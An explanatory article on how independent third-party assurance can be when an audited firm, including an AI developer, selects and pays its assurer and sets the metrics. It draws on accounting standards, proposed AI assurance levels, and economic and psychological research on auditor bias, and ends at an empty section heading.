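# Independence of Third-Party Assurance When the Audited Firm Selects the Assurer and the Metrics

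## What is external assurance, and what does independence mean?

External assurance is an outsider's conclusion, based on evidence, about whether a firm's claim or figure meets stated criteria. The most familiar kind is the financial audit, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the profits and debts a company reports. Companies also buy assurance on their greenhouse gas emissions, legal compliance and internal controls. Readers have limited reason to trust a company's word alone, because the company knows more about its own affairs than they do and has an interest in looking good.

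Companies that develop AI models also publish figures about themselves, including how much computing they used to train a model, how it scored on tests of dangerous abilities, and what incidents followed its release. Outsiders check some of these figures, but most of the checks are not assurance in the accountants' sense. An assurer is the person or body that gives an assurance conclusion ("auditor" is a narrower word, for financial audits and for laws that use it). In the usual arrangement, called the client-pays model, the firm under examination chooses and pays the assurer. Often the firm also decides what to measure. Accountants have long asked whether an assurer in that position can be independent, but the question is fairly new in AI.

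### The three parties

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets the general rules for assurance outside the financial accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote it for accountants, but other competent assurers may choose to follow it. Every engagement under the standard has at least three parties: a responsible party, which answers for the matter being assured; an assurer; and the intended users, who base decisions on the result.

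Suppose a developer announces that it trained its newest model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training). The developer is the responsible party. The assurer might be an accounting firm with some engineers on the team. The users are whoever relies on the number, perhaps a customer, an investor, or a regulator whose rules start at a certain amount of computing. *Three-party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes users as typically the people who receive the responsible party's services, assets or information.

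Someone also has to measure the matter, and someone has to agree the terms of the work with the assurer. The IAASB calls whoever agrees the terms the engaging party, which could be a legislature or the users themselves. In many engagements, though, the same firm is responsible for the matter, measures it and hires the assurer. The standard's example is a company that engages an assurer to examine its report on its own sustainability practices.

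The rules on overlapping roles restrict the assurer more than the audited firm. An assurer cannot also be the responsible party, the engaging party or a user. The firm can be the engaging party, and can also be a user as long as it is not the only one. The three-party structure therefore prevents an assurer from vouching for its own affairs but still lets a firm choose its assurer. Users may have a say in what the engagement must cover, but when a report circulates widely, the assurer may be unable to identify them all, and unidentified users cannot negotiate the terms.

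### Subject matter, criteria, evidence, conclusion

In the example, the subject matter is the training of the model, and 3 × 10²⁵ is the information the developer gets by applying its criteria to that training. The criteria are the rules for counting, which determine, for instance, whether the total includes operations from abandoned training runs. They must be suitable for the purpose, and the users must be able to see them.

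The evidence might consist of hardware logs, invoices from a cloud provider and interviews with engineers. The assurer decides which checks to make and how many. Such evidence is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive", in the IAASB's phrase.

Finally, the assurer writes a conclusion on whether the figure is free of material misstatement, meaning errors big enough to change a reader's decision. The conclusion gives either reasonable assurance or a weaker form called limited assurance. Omissions count as misstatements, so an assurer who gives a clean conclusion on a developer's list of incidents also takes responsibility for whether the list omits incidents that the criteria require. Checking for omissions is much harder than confirming that the listed incidents took place.

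If the criteria are unsuitable, or the assurer does not expect to get the evidence it needs, it must raise the problem with the engaging party. If the problem isn't fixed, the assurer must decline the assurance engagement unless the law requires it to accept. The engaging party can still ask for a different service.

### Services that resemble assurance

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree in advance on specific checks, and the accountant reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. For example, a developer might ask a firm to compare fifty entries in its incident log with the corresponding customer complaints. The report would state how many agreed. The reader would have to judge whether fifty was enough and whether the log is complete.

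Consulting generally serves only the client, and the client and consultant decide the scope together. For example, helping a developer design its incident log is consulting.

A certification body issues a certificate that an organisation, product or process conforms to a published standard. For example, it might confirm that a developer's procedures for managing AI meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for such procedures. That certificate covers how the company organises its work, so a reader cannot infer from it that any particular test score is right. Certification is hard to separate clearly from assurance, because a certifier also compares something with criteria and reports a result. In practice, the two differ in the professional rules that the certifier follows and in what the certificate covers.

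An external evaluator (an outside body that tests models or reviews safety claims) might spend two weeks trying to get an unreleased model to break into computer networks and then send its developer the results. The evaluator has produced a new measurement, but it usually hasn't given a formal conclusion on whether the developer's own published figures are right. Such testing could in principle become assurance, because ISAE 3000 includes direct engagements, in which the assurer does the measuring itself. But the evaluator would need criteria that readers can see, enough evidence to support a conclusion, a written report, readers other than the developer, and ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as those accountants follow.

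Accountants are supposed to distinguish these services in their reports. Under the framework that accompanies the standard, a report on some other kind of work should not use the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" inappropriately, because this could confuse readers. That guidance applies only to people who work under the IAASB's standards, so it does not cover an AI company that describes two weeks of testing as an audit.

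### Independence of mind and in appearance

ISAE 3000 relies on a code of ethics from a sister body, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). The code's 2025 edition, which ACCA (the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants) publishes for its members, divides independence into two components. An assurer has independence of mind when it can reach a conclusion without influences that compromise its professional judgement. It has independence in appearance when it avoids facts and circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that its integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

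The code has the second component because nobody can inspect a state of mind. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, an explainer from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), states that "independence of mind is not enough". An evaluator who owns shares in a developer may report every failure honestly, but readers would still have good reason to discount the praise. Conversely, an assurer with no visible ties may still be biased, out of admiration for the firm or hope of future work.

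The third party in the test is imaginary. The accountant decides what a reasonable outsider would conclude from the facts that the accountant knows or ought to know. This may well discipline the accountant's reasoning, but it does not involve showing the facts to an actual outsider.

### Five threats to independence

The code sorts the circumstances that can undermine independence into five categories of threat. Imaginary cases from AI development give an idea of each.

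- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the assurer's judgement. A small evaluation company earns half its income from one developer and would have to lay off staff if that developer left.
- Self-review: the assurer fails to judge properly something that it, or a colleague, did earlier. A consultancy builds a developer's tests for knowledge of biological weapons and a year later gives a conclusion on whether the reported scores are sound.
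- Advocacy: the assurer promotes the client's position so far that its objectivity suffers. The head of an evaluation company tells a parliamentary committee that a developer's safeguards work while her own team is still checking them.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the assurer too sympathetic, or too ready to accept the client's work. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, spend eighteen months at desks beside the researchers whose results they check.
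- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the assurer from acting objectively. A developer's manager mentions that evaluators who publish harsh findings tend not to get early access to the next model.

One circumstance can create several threats. IFAC's *Final Pronouncement Fees*, which amended the code, states that a fee negotiated with and paid by an audit client creates a self-interest threat and might create an intimidation threat. The accounting profession's own rule-makers therefore acknowledge that, at least for financial audits, the ordinary client-pays model endangers independence.

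Under the code, an accountant who finds a threat judges whether it is at an acceptable level and can continue the work if it is. If it is not, the accountant removes its cause, applies safeguards that reduce it, or declines the job. The accountant again judges what is acceptable from the point of view of the imaginary third party.

### Assurers who are not accountants

Engineering consultancies and certification bodies also check company figures, but the accountants' code did not originally bind them. IESBA tried to close that gap for one subject with its International Ethics Standards for Sustainability Assurance (IESSA). IESBA's *Technical Overview* (2025) explains that the standards are for every provider of sustainability assurance, whatever its profession. It adds that, for engagements within their full scope, they set the same high standards of independence as for audits of financial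 statements. The five threats carry over too. A later comparison with the audit rules (IESBA, 2025) lists the sections on threats, conflicts of interest and fees among those that add no requirements to the audit version.

Under the rules, an assurer may not take on management responsibility for a client. If the client is a public interest entity, typically a listed company, the assurer also may not sell it other services that might lead the assurer to review its own work. Assurers must resist certain pressures, which IESBA says include a client's attempt to change the scope of the work to influence how people see the client's practices. IESBA does let one firm perform both the financial audit and the sustainability assurance for the same client, and it saw no threat in the combination, which is a generous view given its code's provisions on fees.

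IESSA's independence rules apply only where a company reports under a general purpose framework (a set of reporting rules meant for a broad readership) and either the law requires the information or the company publishes it to support decisions by investors or other users. For other sustainability engagements, accountants must follow an older part of the code, and IESBA only encourages other providers to do so. The definition of sustainability is wide and includes matters that the company itself designates. A developer's electricity use could easily fall under these rules, but a test score on a model's launch page, outside any such framework, probably would not.

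IESBA has no power to impose the standards. They bind assurers through national adoption, or through an assurance standard that refers to them. For instance, the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) requires practitioners under that standard to comply with the IESBA code or with rules at least as demanding. The requirement generally applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. IESBA's *Sustainability Reporting and Assurance* page lists ten jurisdictions that had adopted IESSA or a local equivalent by June 2026, including Australia, India and the United Kingdom. The United States was still considering adoption.

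### Five decisions that give power over an assurer

The five threats describe what can go wrong with an assurer's judgement. The source of the pressure on that judgement depends on who makes five decisions about the work.

The firm's management may appoint the assurer, but under ISAE 3000 the users or a legislature may also do so, and in the public sector the law sometimes mandates the appointment. Whoever appoints the assurer can usually decline to reappoint them.

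The party that pays the assurer need not be the one that appoints it. A regulator could choose the assurer and bill the developer, or a charity could fund an evaluator that the developer picked.

The criteria for an assurance engagement may come from law, from a recognised expert body, or from the firm itself, which develops them for that engagement. When deciding whether an engagement has a rational purpose, the assurer may consider who selected the criteria and how much room for bias they leave. The IAASB thinks a rational purpose is more likely if the users chose the criteria or helped to choose them.

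The firm's computers hold most of the evidence an assurer would want to see, and the firm can restrict access to it. An assurer must not accept an assurance engagement if it believes a limit in the proposed terms will leave it unable to give a conclusion, but this rule can still allow narrower limits.

The audited firm can have some control over what the assurer publishes. ISAE 3000 calls for a written report, but under the code that ACCA publishes, accountants must keep what they learn on the job confidential unless the client authorises disclosure or they have a legal or professional duty or right to disclose it. A contract can go further and give the firm a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the assurer's published report. However, the law requires some public-sector assurers to report directly to a minister, the legislature or the public if the body they are examining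 tries to limit their work.

Independence rules cover these decisions unevenly. The IAASB's summary of the independence issues in the ethics code includes shareholdings, loans, family ties, long association, gifts, lawsuits and fees. Payment is the only one of the five decisions on that list. Criteria and access appear elsewhere, as conditions for accepting the work. An accountant can therefore satisfy every item on the list while applying definitions that the client wrote.

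An assurer can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Suppose an evaluator takes no money from a developer and designs its own tests. It can still test only the model version that the developer lets it use, and its contract may allow the developer to cut passages from its report. Or suppose a regulator appoints an assurer, pays it from public funds, gives it full access to the developer's records and publishes whatever it writes, but the developer decides what counts as an "incident". If the definition excludes every event that staff caught before a customer noticed, the assurer can work honestly and thoroughly, correctly report that the developer had three incidents last year, and still omit those events.

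## How much do limited and reasonable assurance promise?

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the assurer checks less and reports whether anything it found suggests a material error. For reasonable assurance, it checks extensively and gives an opinion on whether the figure complies with the developer's criteria. For the developer that reported 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limited conclusion would read roughly, "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the figure departs materially from the developer's criteria." The reasonable one would read, "In our opinion, the figure complies with the criteria in all material respects."

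An assurer could truthfully write the limited conclusion after opening one file or a thousand. The IAASB therefore requires assurers to summarise their work in a limited assurance report under ISAE 3000, and to warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee either, because the assurer tests only a selection of items and a firm's own controls can fail.

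ISAE 3000 would govern assurance on a developer's training compute, test scores or incidents. The newer ISSA 5000 covers sustainability information, such as a developer's greenhouse gas emissions. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Jurisdictional Adoption Details*, updated in September 2026, confirms that the standard takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, although assurers may apply it earlier. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), a national edition of the IAASB's text, sets out many of the rules for limited and reasonable assurance in parallel columns, so it is a useful guide to how the two differ in practice, even for figures outside its scope.

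### What the assurer does at each level

The assurer first works out where the figure is likely to be wrong. Under ISSA 5000, an assurer giving limited assurance assesses the risk of error for each disclosure as a whole, while one giving reasonable assurance must assess it for each claim the disclosure implies, which the standard calls an assertion. For training compute, the first assurer would consider how likely the total is to be wrong. The second would consider separately whether the developer included every training run, calculated the operations correctly and attributed them to the right model. An assurer who considers only the total can more easily overlook a missing run.

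The two levels also differ in how the assurer examines internal controls, the firm's own procedures for preventing or catching mistakes, such as software that logs every training job automatically. For limited assurance, the assurer can learn about the controls by asking staff, and needs to go further only if it plans to use them as evidence. For reasonable assurance, it must also judge whether the relevant controls are well designed and confirm, by some means other than asking staff, that the firm has put them in place. It must test how well they work if it relies on them or if no other check could supply enough evidence. The second condition might well apply to a total that a developer compiles from millions of automatic log entries, since nobody can recheck each entry by hand.

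In a reasonable assurance engagement, ISSA 5000 requires the assurer to always treat the possibility that managers override controls as a serious risk of fraud. The assurer must test the adjustments managers made while compiling the information and ask the staff involved about unusual ones. For limited assurance, it must ask management about material adjustments and consider whether to do more. The assurer must respond to suspected fraud at both levels, but only reasonable assurance requires it to look for management override.

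Many checks compare a figure with what other data would lead the assurer to expect. Suppose a developer's user numbers double while its reported incidents fall by half. An assurer giving limited assurance must ask management about the difference and decide from the answer whether to do more work. For reasonable assurance, it must also get evidence for the answer. According to the IAASB, reasonable assurance also requires expectations precise enough to reveal a material error, whereas an assurer giving limited assurance may test only whether a trend points in the expected direction and may use quarterly rather than monthly data.

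The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) illustrates professional scepticism with the example of a food company whose emissions and waste have fallen. Its managers explain that a lockdown cut production. But the company makes tinned and dry foods, which people might be expected to buy more of during a lockdown. The assurance team checks the sales records, finds that sales rose, and asks management harder questions. Assurers need this scepticism at both levels, but the limited assurance rules would give a less curious team more room to accept the first answer.

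An assurer that samples records may select fewer for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance. ISSA 5000 has a single rule on sample size for both levels. The sample must be big enough to reduce sampling risk "to an appropriately low level", and the assurer decides what is low enough.

Evidence from outside the firm is valuable because the firm has less opportunity to shape it. A cloud provider could confirm how many hours of computing a developer rented. For reasonable assurance, ISSA 5000 requires the assurer to consider seeking such confirmation, though the assurer may decide against it. The standard has no matching requirement for limited assurance. Its rules on responding to risk do not prescribe site visits at either level, so the assurer decides whether to inspect a data centre in person.

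Some figures, including most emissions totals, are estimates. For limited assurance, the assurer evaluates whether the firm's estimation method is appropriate and consistently applied. For reasonable assurance, the assurer must do at least one of three things: test the method along with its assumptions and data, produce its own estimate for comparison, or look for later events that show whether the firm's estimate was right.

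If an assurer giving limited assurance finds something that makes it believe the information may be materially wrong, it must keep investigating until it can either conclude that a material error is unlikely or confirm one. The IAASB's guide calls this a "deep dive". The main weakness of limited assurance is therefore that its lighter checks are less likely to find a warning sign.

### Putting numbers on the difference

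Auditors often express the relation between risk and work with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the firm's controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the assurer's checks miss it. Audit risk is the chance that all three happen, so that a materially wrong figure gets a clean conclusion. ISAE 3000 lists the same three components for what it calls engagement risk.

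The assurer directly influences only detection risk. Suppose it puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. The chance that the figure is materially wrong before the assurer starts is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To bring audit risk down to 5%, the assurer needs a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125, which means missing no more than one material error in eight. If the target is 20%, it can accept a detection risk of 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 and miss half of them.

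A reader who sees a clean conclusion wants to know instead how likely the figure is to be wrong given that the assurer found nothing. Of 100 such figures, 60 are right, and all 60 get a clean conclusion if the assurer never raises a false alarm. With the 5% target, 5 wrong figures also get one, so 5 of 65 clean conclusions (about 8%) are mistaken. With the 20% target, 20 of 80 (25%) are mistaken.

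The difference affects how many records an assurer has to check. Suppose an assurer picks entries at random from a long incident log and compares each with the original records. If 5% of the entries are wrong, the chance that a sample of n entries contains no error is 0.95 to the power of n. For 59 entries, that chance is just under 5%. An assurer who checks 59 entries and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate in the log is below 5%. After 32 error-free entries, the assurer can be 80% confident of this.

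These sample sizes assume that the assurer sets inherent and control risk at 1, giving the firm no credit for the simplicity of the subject or for its controls. With the earlier values of 0.8 and 0.5, the samples shrink to 41 entries for the 5% target and 14 for the 20% target, if sampling is the only check. A sample of any size drawn from the log will not reveal an incident that nobody recorded.

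The 20% target is only an illustration, because the standards set no percentage for limited assurance. The IAASB thinks the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified and treats the weighing of risks as a matter of judgement. Limited assurance must be "meaningful", meaning likely to raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". It can range from that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. The guide to ISSA 5000 adds that there is no minimum amount of further checking, although the assurer must still gather enough evidence to support its conclusion. Two limited assurance reports with almost identical wording can therefore rest on very different amounts of work.

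### Who chooses the level, and what readers make of it

According to the IAASB, the terms of the engagement determine the level of assurance. The law or accepted practice may determine those terms. Where no law applies, a firm that hires its own assurer can usually negotiate the level along with the fee. It can also mix levels in one report if the assurer agrees and the report clearly distinguishes them. For example, a developer could buy reasonable assurance for its electricity use and limited assurance for its incident count.

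The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires limited assurance for the reports it covers. The IAASB's January 2025 guide describes this as the rule for "the initial years of reporting", because the directive then provided for a later move to reasonable assurance if the European Commission found it feasible. In February 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that move as part of its Omnibus package to simplify reporting, so that companies would not face rising assurance costs. The amendments that the EU adopted in early 2026 removed the planned move.

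This choice matters more if readers fail to notice how much weaker limited assurance is. Simnett (2012), in *Assurance of sustainability reports*, reviewed the responses to a draft of the revised ISAE 3000 and found that a number of parties had concerns about the distinction between the levels. Those parties follow standard-setting closely, so their concerns don't show how ordinary readers react. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) notes that most investors are used to audited accounts and may expect the same level of confidence in sustainability information. The required layout may not help them much, since a report at either level must have a title identifying it as an independent assurance report, and the warning about the lower level appears further down, in the summary of the work.

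### Levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for checks on the safety and security of the most advanced AI developers. It uses "audit" for rigorous outside verification with access to non-public information, a broader meaning than in accounting. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical obstacles well, but their employers could gain work if developers adopted the scheme.

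| Level | Duration | Typical access and methods | What it can still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Hidden training runs, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
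| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; log samples; records of how the company allocates computing; repeats of some internal tests | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process or decision | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
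| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independently selected teams | Evasion techniques unknown even to well-resourced experts | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The contributors want all frontier developers to meet at least AAL-1 and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. Developers and evaluators had already piloted AAL-1 by January 2026. AAL-2 still needed standard methods and ways to protect the developers' intellectual property. The contributors judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and their dates for both depend on large investments starting soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

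For the claim of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the levels differ mostly in how much the outsider must trust the developer. At AAL-1, the outsider would rely on the developer's statements about training. At AAL-2, it could check the claim against samples of training logs and records of how the developer allocated its computing, but it would still assume that the developer was not actively deceiving it. At AAL-3, the outsider could detect a large undisclosed training run if the developer accounted adequately for its computing. At AAL-4, it should be able to detect even fairly small hidden runs.

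The higher levels are also meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which accurate findings about one part of a company give a misleading impression of the whole. For example, an AAL-1 audit could correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is well protected while its staff use a more dangerous internal model that no outsider has tested. Or the developer may change a safety filter a week after the audit, so that the tested configuration no longer exists.

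These levels correspond poorly to the accountants' two, even though AAL-1 is also called limited assurance. Limited and reasonable assurance differ in how much evidence the assurer gathers about the same claim. As the AALs rise, the scope grows from a single system to the whole company, and the auditor gets deeper access, works longer and takes less on trust from the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 engagements would not count as audits under some standards in other fields. An evaluator who spends three weeks on a model and reports no evidence of dangerous hacking ability has written something that sounds like a limited assurance conclusion, but has usually not met the other conditions of ISAE 3000.

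### Why more checking does not cure dependence or a poor metric

The audit risk model covers errors that an assurer fails to find, but not errors that it finds and then plays down to keep the client. Suppose, for illustration, that a dependent assurer explains away one in five of the material errors it detects. With the earlier values for reasonable assurance, it misses 12.5% of material errors and explains away a fifth of the remaining 87.5%, or another 17.5%. In total, 30% of material errors survive, and the chance of a clean conclusion on a wrong figure rises from 5% to 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Extra testing alone could not reach the 5% target, because the chance would still be 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% even if the assurer detected every error.

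Dependence can also affect the work at an earlier stage, because the assurer chooses the model's inputs. If an assurer who wants to please the client sets control risk at 0.25 when 0.5 would be fair, the permitted detection risk doubles to 0.25 and the sample falls from 41 entries to 28. The working papers still show an audit risk of 5%. Nobody has hidden anything, and the assurer may believe that the client's controls are good.

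A higher level of assurance offers some protection against this. Reasonable assurance leaves less to the assurer's discretion because it requires evidence for management's explanations and tests of management's adjustments. This additional work also gives a reviewer more to examine, since ISAE 3000 requires enough documentation at both levels for an experienced outsider to understand the work and the main judgements. That helps only if someone with no stake in pleasing the client reviews the file. Brundage and colleagues do not expect deeper access to be enough by itself, and they would have someone other than the developer pay from AAL-3 upwards.

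The choice of metric is a separate problem, because every test compares the figure with the criteria. In the IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. The two measures could rank the same companies differently, and an assurer could give reasonable assurance on either. With more testing, readers could be surer of the count of resolved complaints, but they would still learn nothing about unhappy customers who never complained.

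Assurers at both levels must judge whether the criteria are suitable, and under ISAE 3000, criteria unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other. A firm therefore cannot make a bad metric acceptable by changing the level of assurance, and the assurer can object to it. In another example from the guide to ISSA 5000, a mining company reports on its contribution to the United Nations' development goals but leaves out three of them, including the one on life below water. The assurer must determine whether the omission is appropriate, but may not think to question it without knowing that the company's processes could be contaminating water. The guide recommends a team with sound knowledge of the industry, which would spot the gap more easily but would still have to tell a paying client to report on life below water.

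## Why might an assurer chosen and paid by the firm go easy on it?

An assurer that reports a material error in a client's figure may lose the client, and a long-standing client is worth more than this year's fee. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, bases this argument on the cost of learning a new client's business, which makes the first year the most expensive. Auditors competing for the job know that the winner will have an advantage over rivals in later years, so they bid less than the first year will cost them, a practice called low balling. For example, an auditor that expects to spend $3 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards might bid $2 million and later charge $2.5 million. The incumbent can charge more than its later work costs because a rival would have to bear the learning cost again.

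Economists call this later surplus a quasi-rent, and the auditor earns it only while the client stays. In DeAngelo's account, the profits the auditor still expects from the client can weaken its independence. The first-year discount does not itself do so, because the auditor has already given up that money whatever it reports.

### When does an honest report pay?

Suppose an assurer has found a material error and the client wants a clean conclusion anyway. If the assurer cares only about money, it will report honestly when

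p × L > q × V

Here p is the chance that a false clean report comes to light, and L is what the assurer loses if it does. V is the future profit from the client, and q is how much more likely the client is to dismiss the assurer after an adverse report than after a clean one.

Suppose a client is worth $10 million in future profit to the assurer and is 40 percentage points more likely to leave after an adverse report. An honest adverse report then costs the assurer an average of 0.4 × $10 million = $4 million. If being caught going easy on the client would cost $50 million, going easy is more profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 8%. At a 5% chance, for example, the expected penalty is only $2.5 million.

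A delay before exposure can make it profitable again for the assurer to go easy on the firm. If exposure comes five years later and the assurer discounts future money by 10% a year, the $50 million loss is worth about $31 million today. A 10% chance of that loss then has an expected cost of about $3.1 million, which is less than the assurer gains by going easy.

V can be something other than money. An external evaluator that charges nothing may still badly want access to the developer's next model. The incentives of the person who signs the report may also differ from the audit firm's. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) point out in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that a partner's career can depend heavily on one account even when the audit firm could easily survive without it.

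Many assurers would refuse to sign a false report at any price. The condition shows how much they would lose by refusing, and so how much an arrangement relies on their scruples.

### Shopping for a favourable report

A firm can also get a flattering result from honest assessors by asking several and publishing the most favorable answer. Economists have studied this mostly in credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely a borrower or security is to default. Ratings are not assurance conclusions, but the payment arrangement is much the same, since the issuer of the security usually pays for the rating.

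In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assume that rating agencies never lie and that their forecasts are unbiased, meaning right on average. The issuer sees several ratings and discloses only the most favourable before it auctions the asset. This selection gains the issuer little when the asset is simple, because the ratings nearly agree, but it becomes worthwhile when the asset is complex and the ratings differ more. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings became inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, even though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s.

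If assessors' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around zero, the most favorable of three assessments overstates the truth by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the errors are spread. For the most favorable of five, the average is about 1.16. The most favorable of three is too low only if all three assessors err on the low side, which happens one time in eight.

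Suppose a model really refuses 80% of dangerous requests, and outside estimates of that rate have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A developer that commissions three estimates and publishes the highest will report 84.2% on average. With five estimates, it will report 85.8%. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, the highest of three would average 80.8%, a difference few people would care about. The overstatement also shrinks when evaluators share methods. If they use many of the same test questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement from three estimates falls to about 0.60 standard deviations.

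A reader who knew that the developer had commissioned three estimates could make a rough correction, but the published report does not have to mention the other two.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) drops the assumption that raters are honest. In its model, half of all investments are good and half are bad. A rating agency receives a private, imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, then proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so it never buys a bad one. Some investors understand these incentives, while others trust whatever the agency reports. If a highly rated investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency ignored a bad signal. If it did, they disregard its ratings from then on.

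The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever its fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation. This is close to DeAngelo's trade-off, with today's fee in place of future profits. Suppose, for illustration, that the signal is right 80% of the time and a quarter of bad investments default. An agency that ignores a bad signal then has a 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% chance of exposure. If its reputation is worth $50 million, its expected loss is $10 million, so a $5 million fee would not tempt it. In a boom, perhaps only 5% of bad investments default. The chance of exposure drops to 4% and the expected loss to $2 million, which is less than the same fee. Bolton and colleagues also expect investors to be more trusting in a boom, which raises the fee an agency can charge for a good rating.

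In Bolton and colleagues' model, competition between rating agencies often makes matters worse. A second agency gives investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating, and under a broad range of assumptions the market is less efficient with two agencies than with one. The model also finds that an agency is more inclined to inflate ratings for its important clients. Ho (2019), in a doctoral thesis on accounting firms, concludes that audit quality is highest at an intermediate level of competition, because a monopolist has little reason to make an effort and very intense competition erodes the profits from careful work.

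An evaluator paid a fixed fee has less reason to inflate its findings than the agencies in the model, which earn nothing from a bad rating. But a developer can still commission three evaluations and publish only one.

### Bias without intent

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think the deliberate leniency described so far is the exception. Under their theory of "moral seduction", pressures on professionals build up gradually, and most who slant their conclusions believe they are being fair.

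Several psychological habits contribute. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. In experiments that Moore and colleagues cite, people on opposite sides of a dispute read the same material and formed views that favoured their own side. People are also more willing to approve someone else's self-serving proposal than to make one themselves, and approving the client's proposal is most of an auditor's job. People who must justify a decision to an audience whose wishes they know also tend to shift towards those wishes.

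An auditor's leniency can grow over the years. In Moore and colleagues' illustration, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year the client goes slightly beyond what is allowed, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and client are working together on a cover-up. At each step the auditor can accept a certain loss now or risk a worse one later, and people facing that choice tend to take the risk.

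*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested parts of this account in three experiments. The first used 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

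The gap is modest, but it appeared with no money at stake and no client to face. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, since they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The experiment does not support the idea that approving a company's answer is riskier than judging afresh. Some auditors worked out their own answer before deciding whether to accept the company's, and this made no significant difference.

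In the second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their principals, the agents privately gave their honest estimate of the company's value and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million set by a panel of experts. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

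The size of the agents' financial stake had no significant effect on these private estimates, and agents on a flat fee favoured their principals about as much as agents with a share in the outcome. The third experiment paid every agent the same fixed fee and varied how well the agents knew their principals, and the bias still appeared in every condition. If this holds for assurers, changing who pays would not be enough if the assurer still sees itself as working for the developer. However, each combination of role and payment had only about nine agents, too few to rule out a moderate effect of money. The agents had also spent the session openly advocating for their principals, which an assurer is not supposed to do.

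Unconscious bias is a problem for the incentive condition, because p × L deters only people who think they are doing something that could be exposed. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, objects for this reason to treating the problem as deliberate corruption that could be cured with appeals to conscience or threats of punishment.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants accepts that auditors come under pressure but holds that they can still be independent enough for readers to rely on them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson answered the moral seduction paper by recommending trust in the profession and more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing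 are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson's call for more data was reasonable, though, because Moore and colleagues acknowledge having only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers the quality of audits.

### What pushes the other way?

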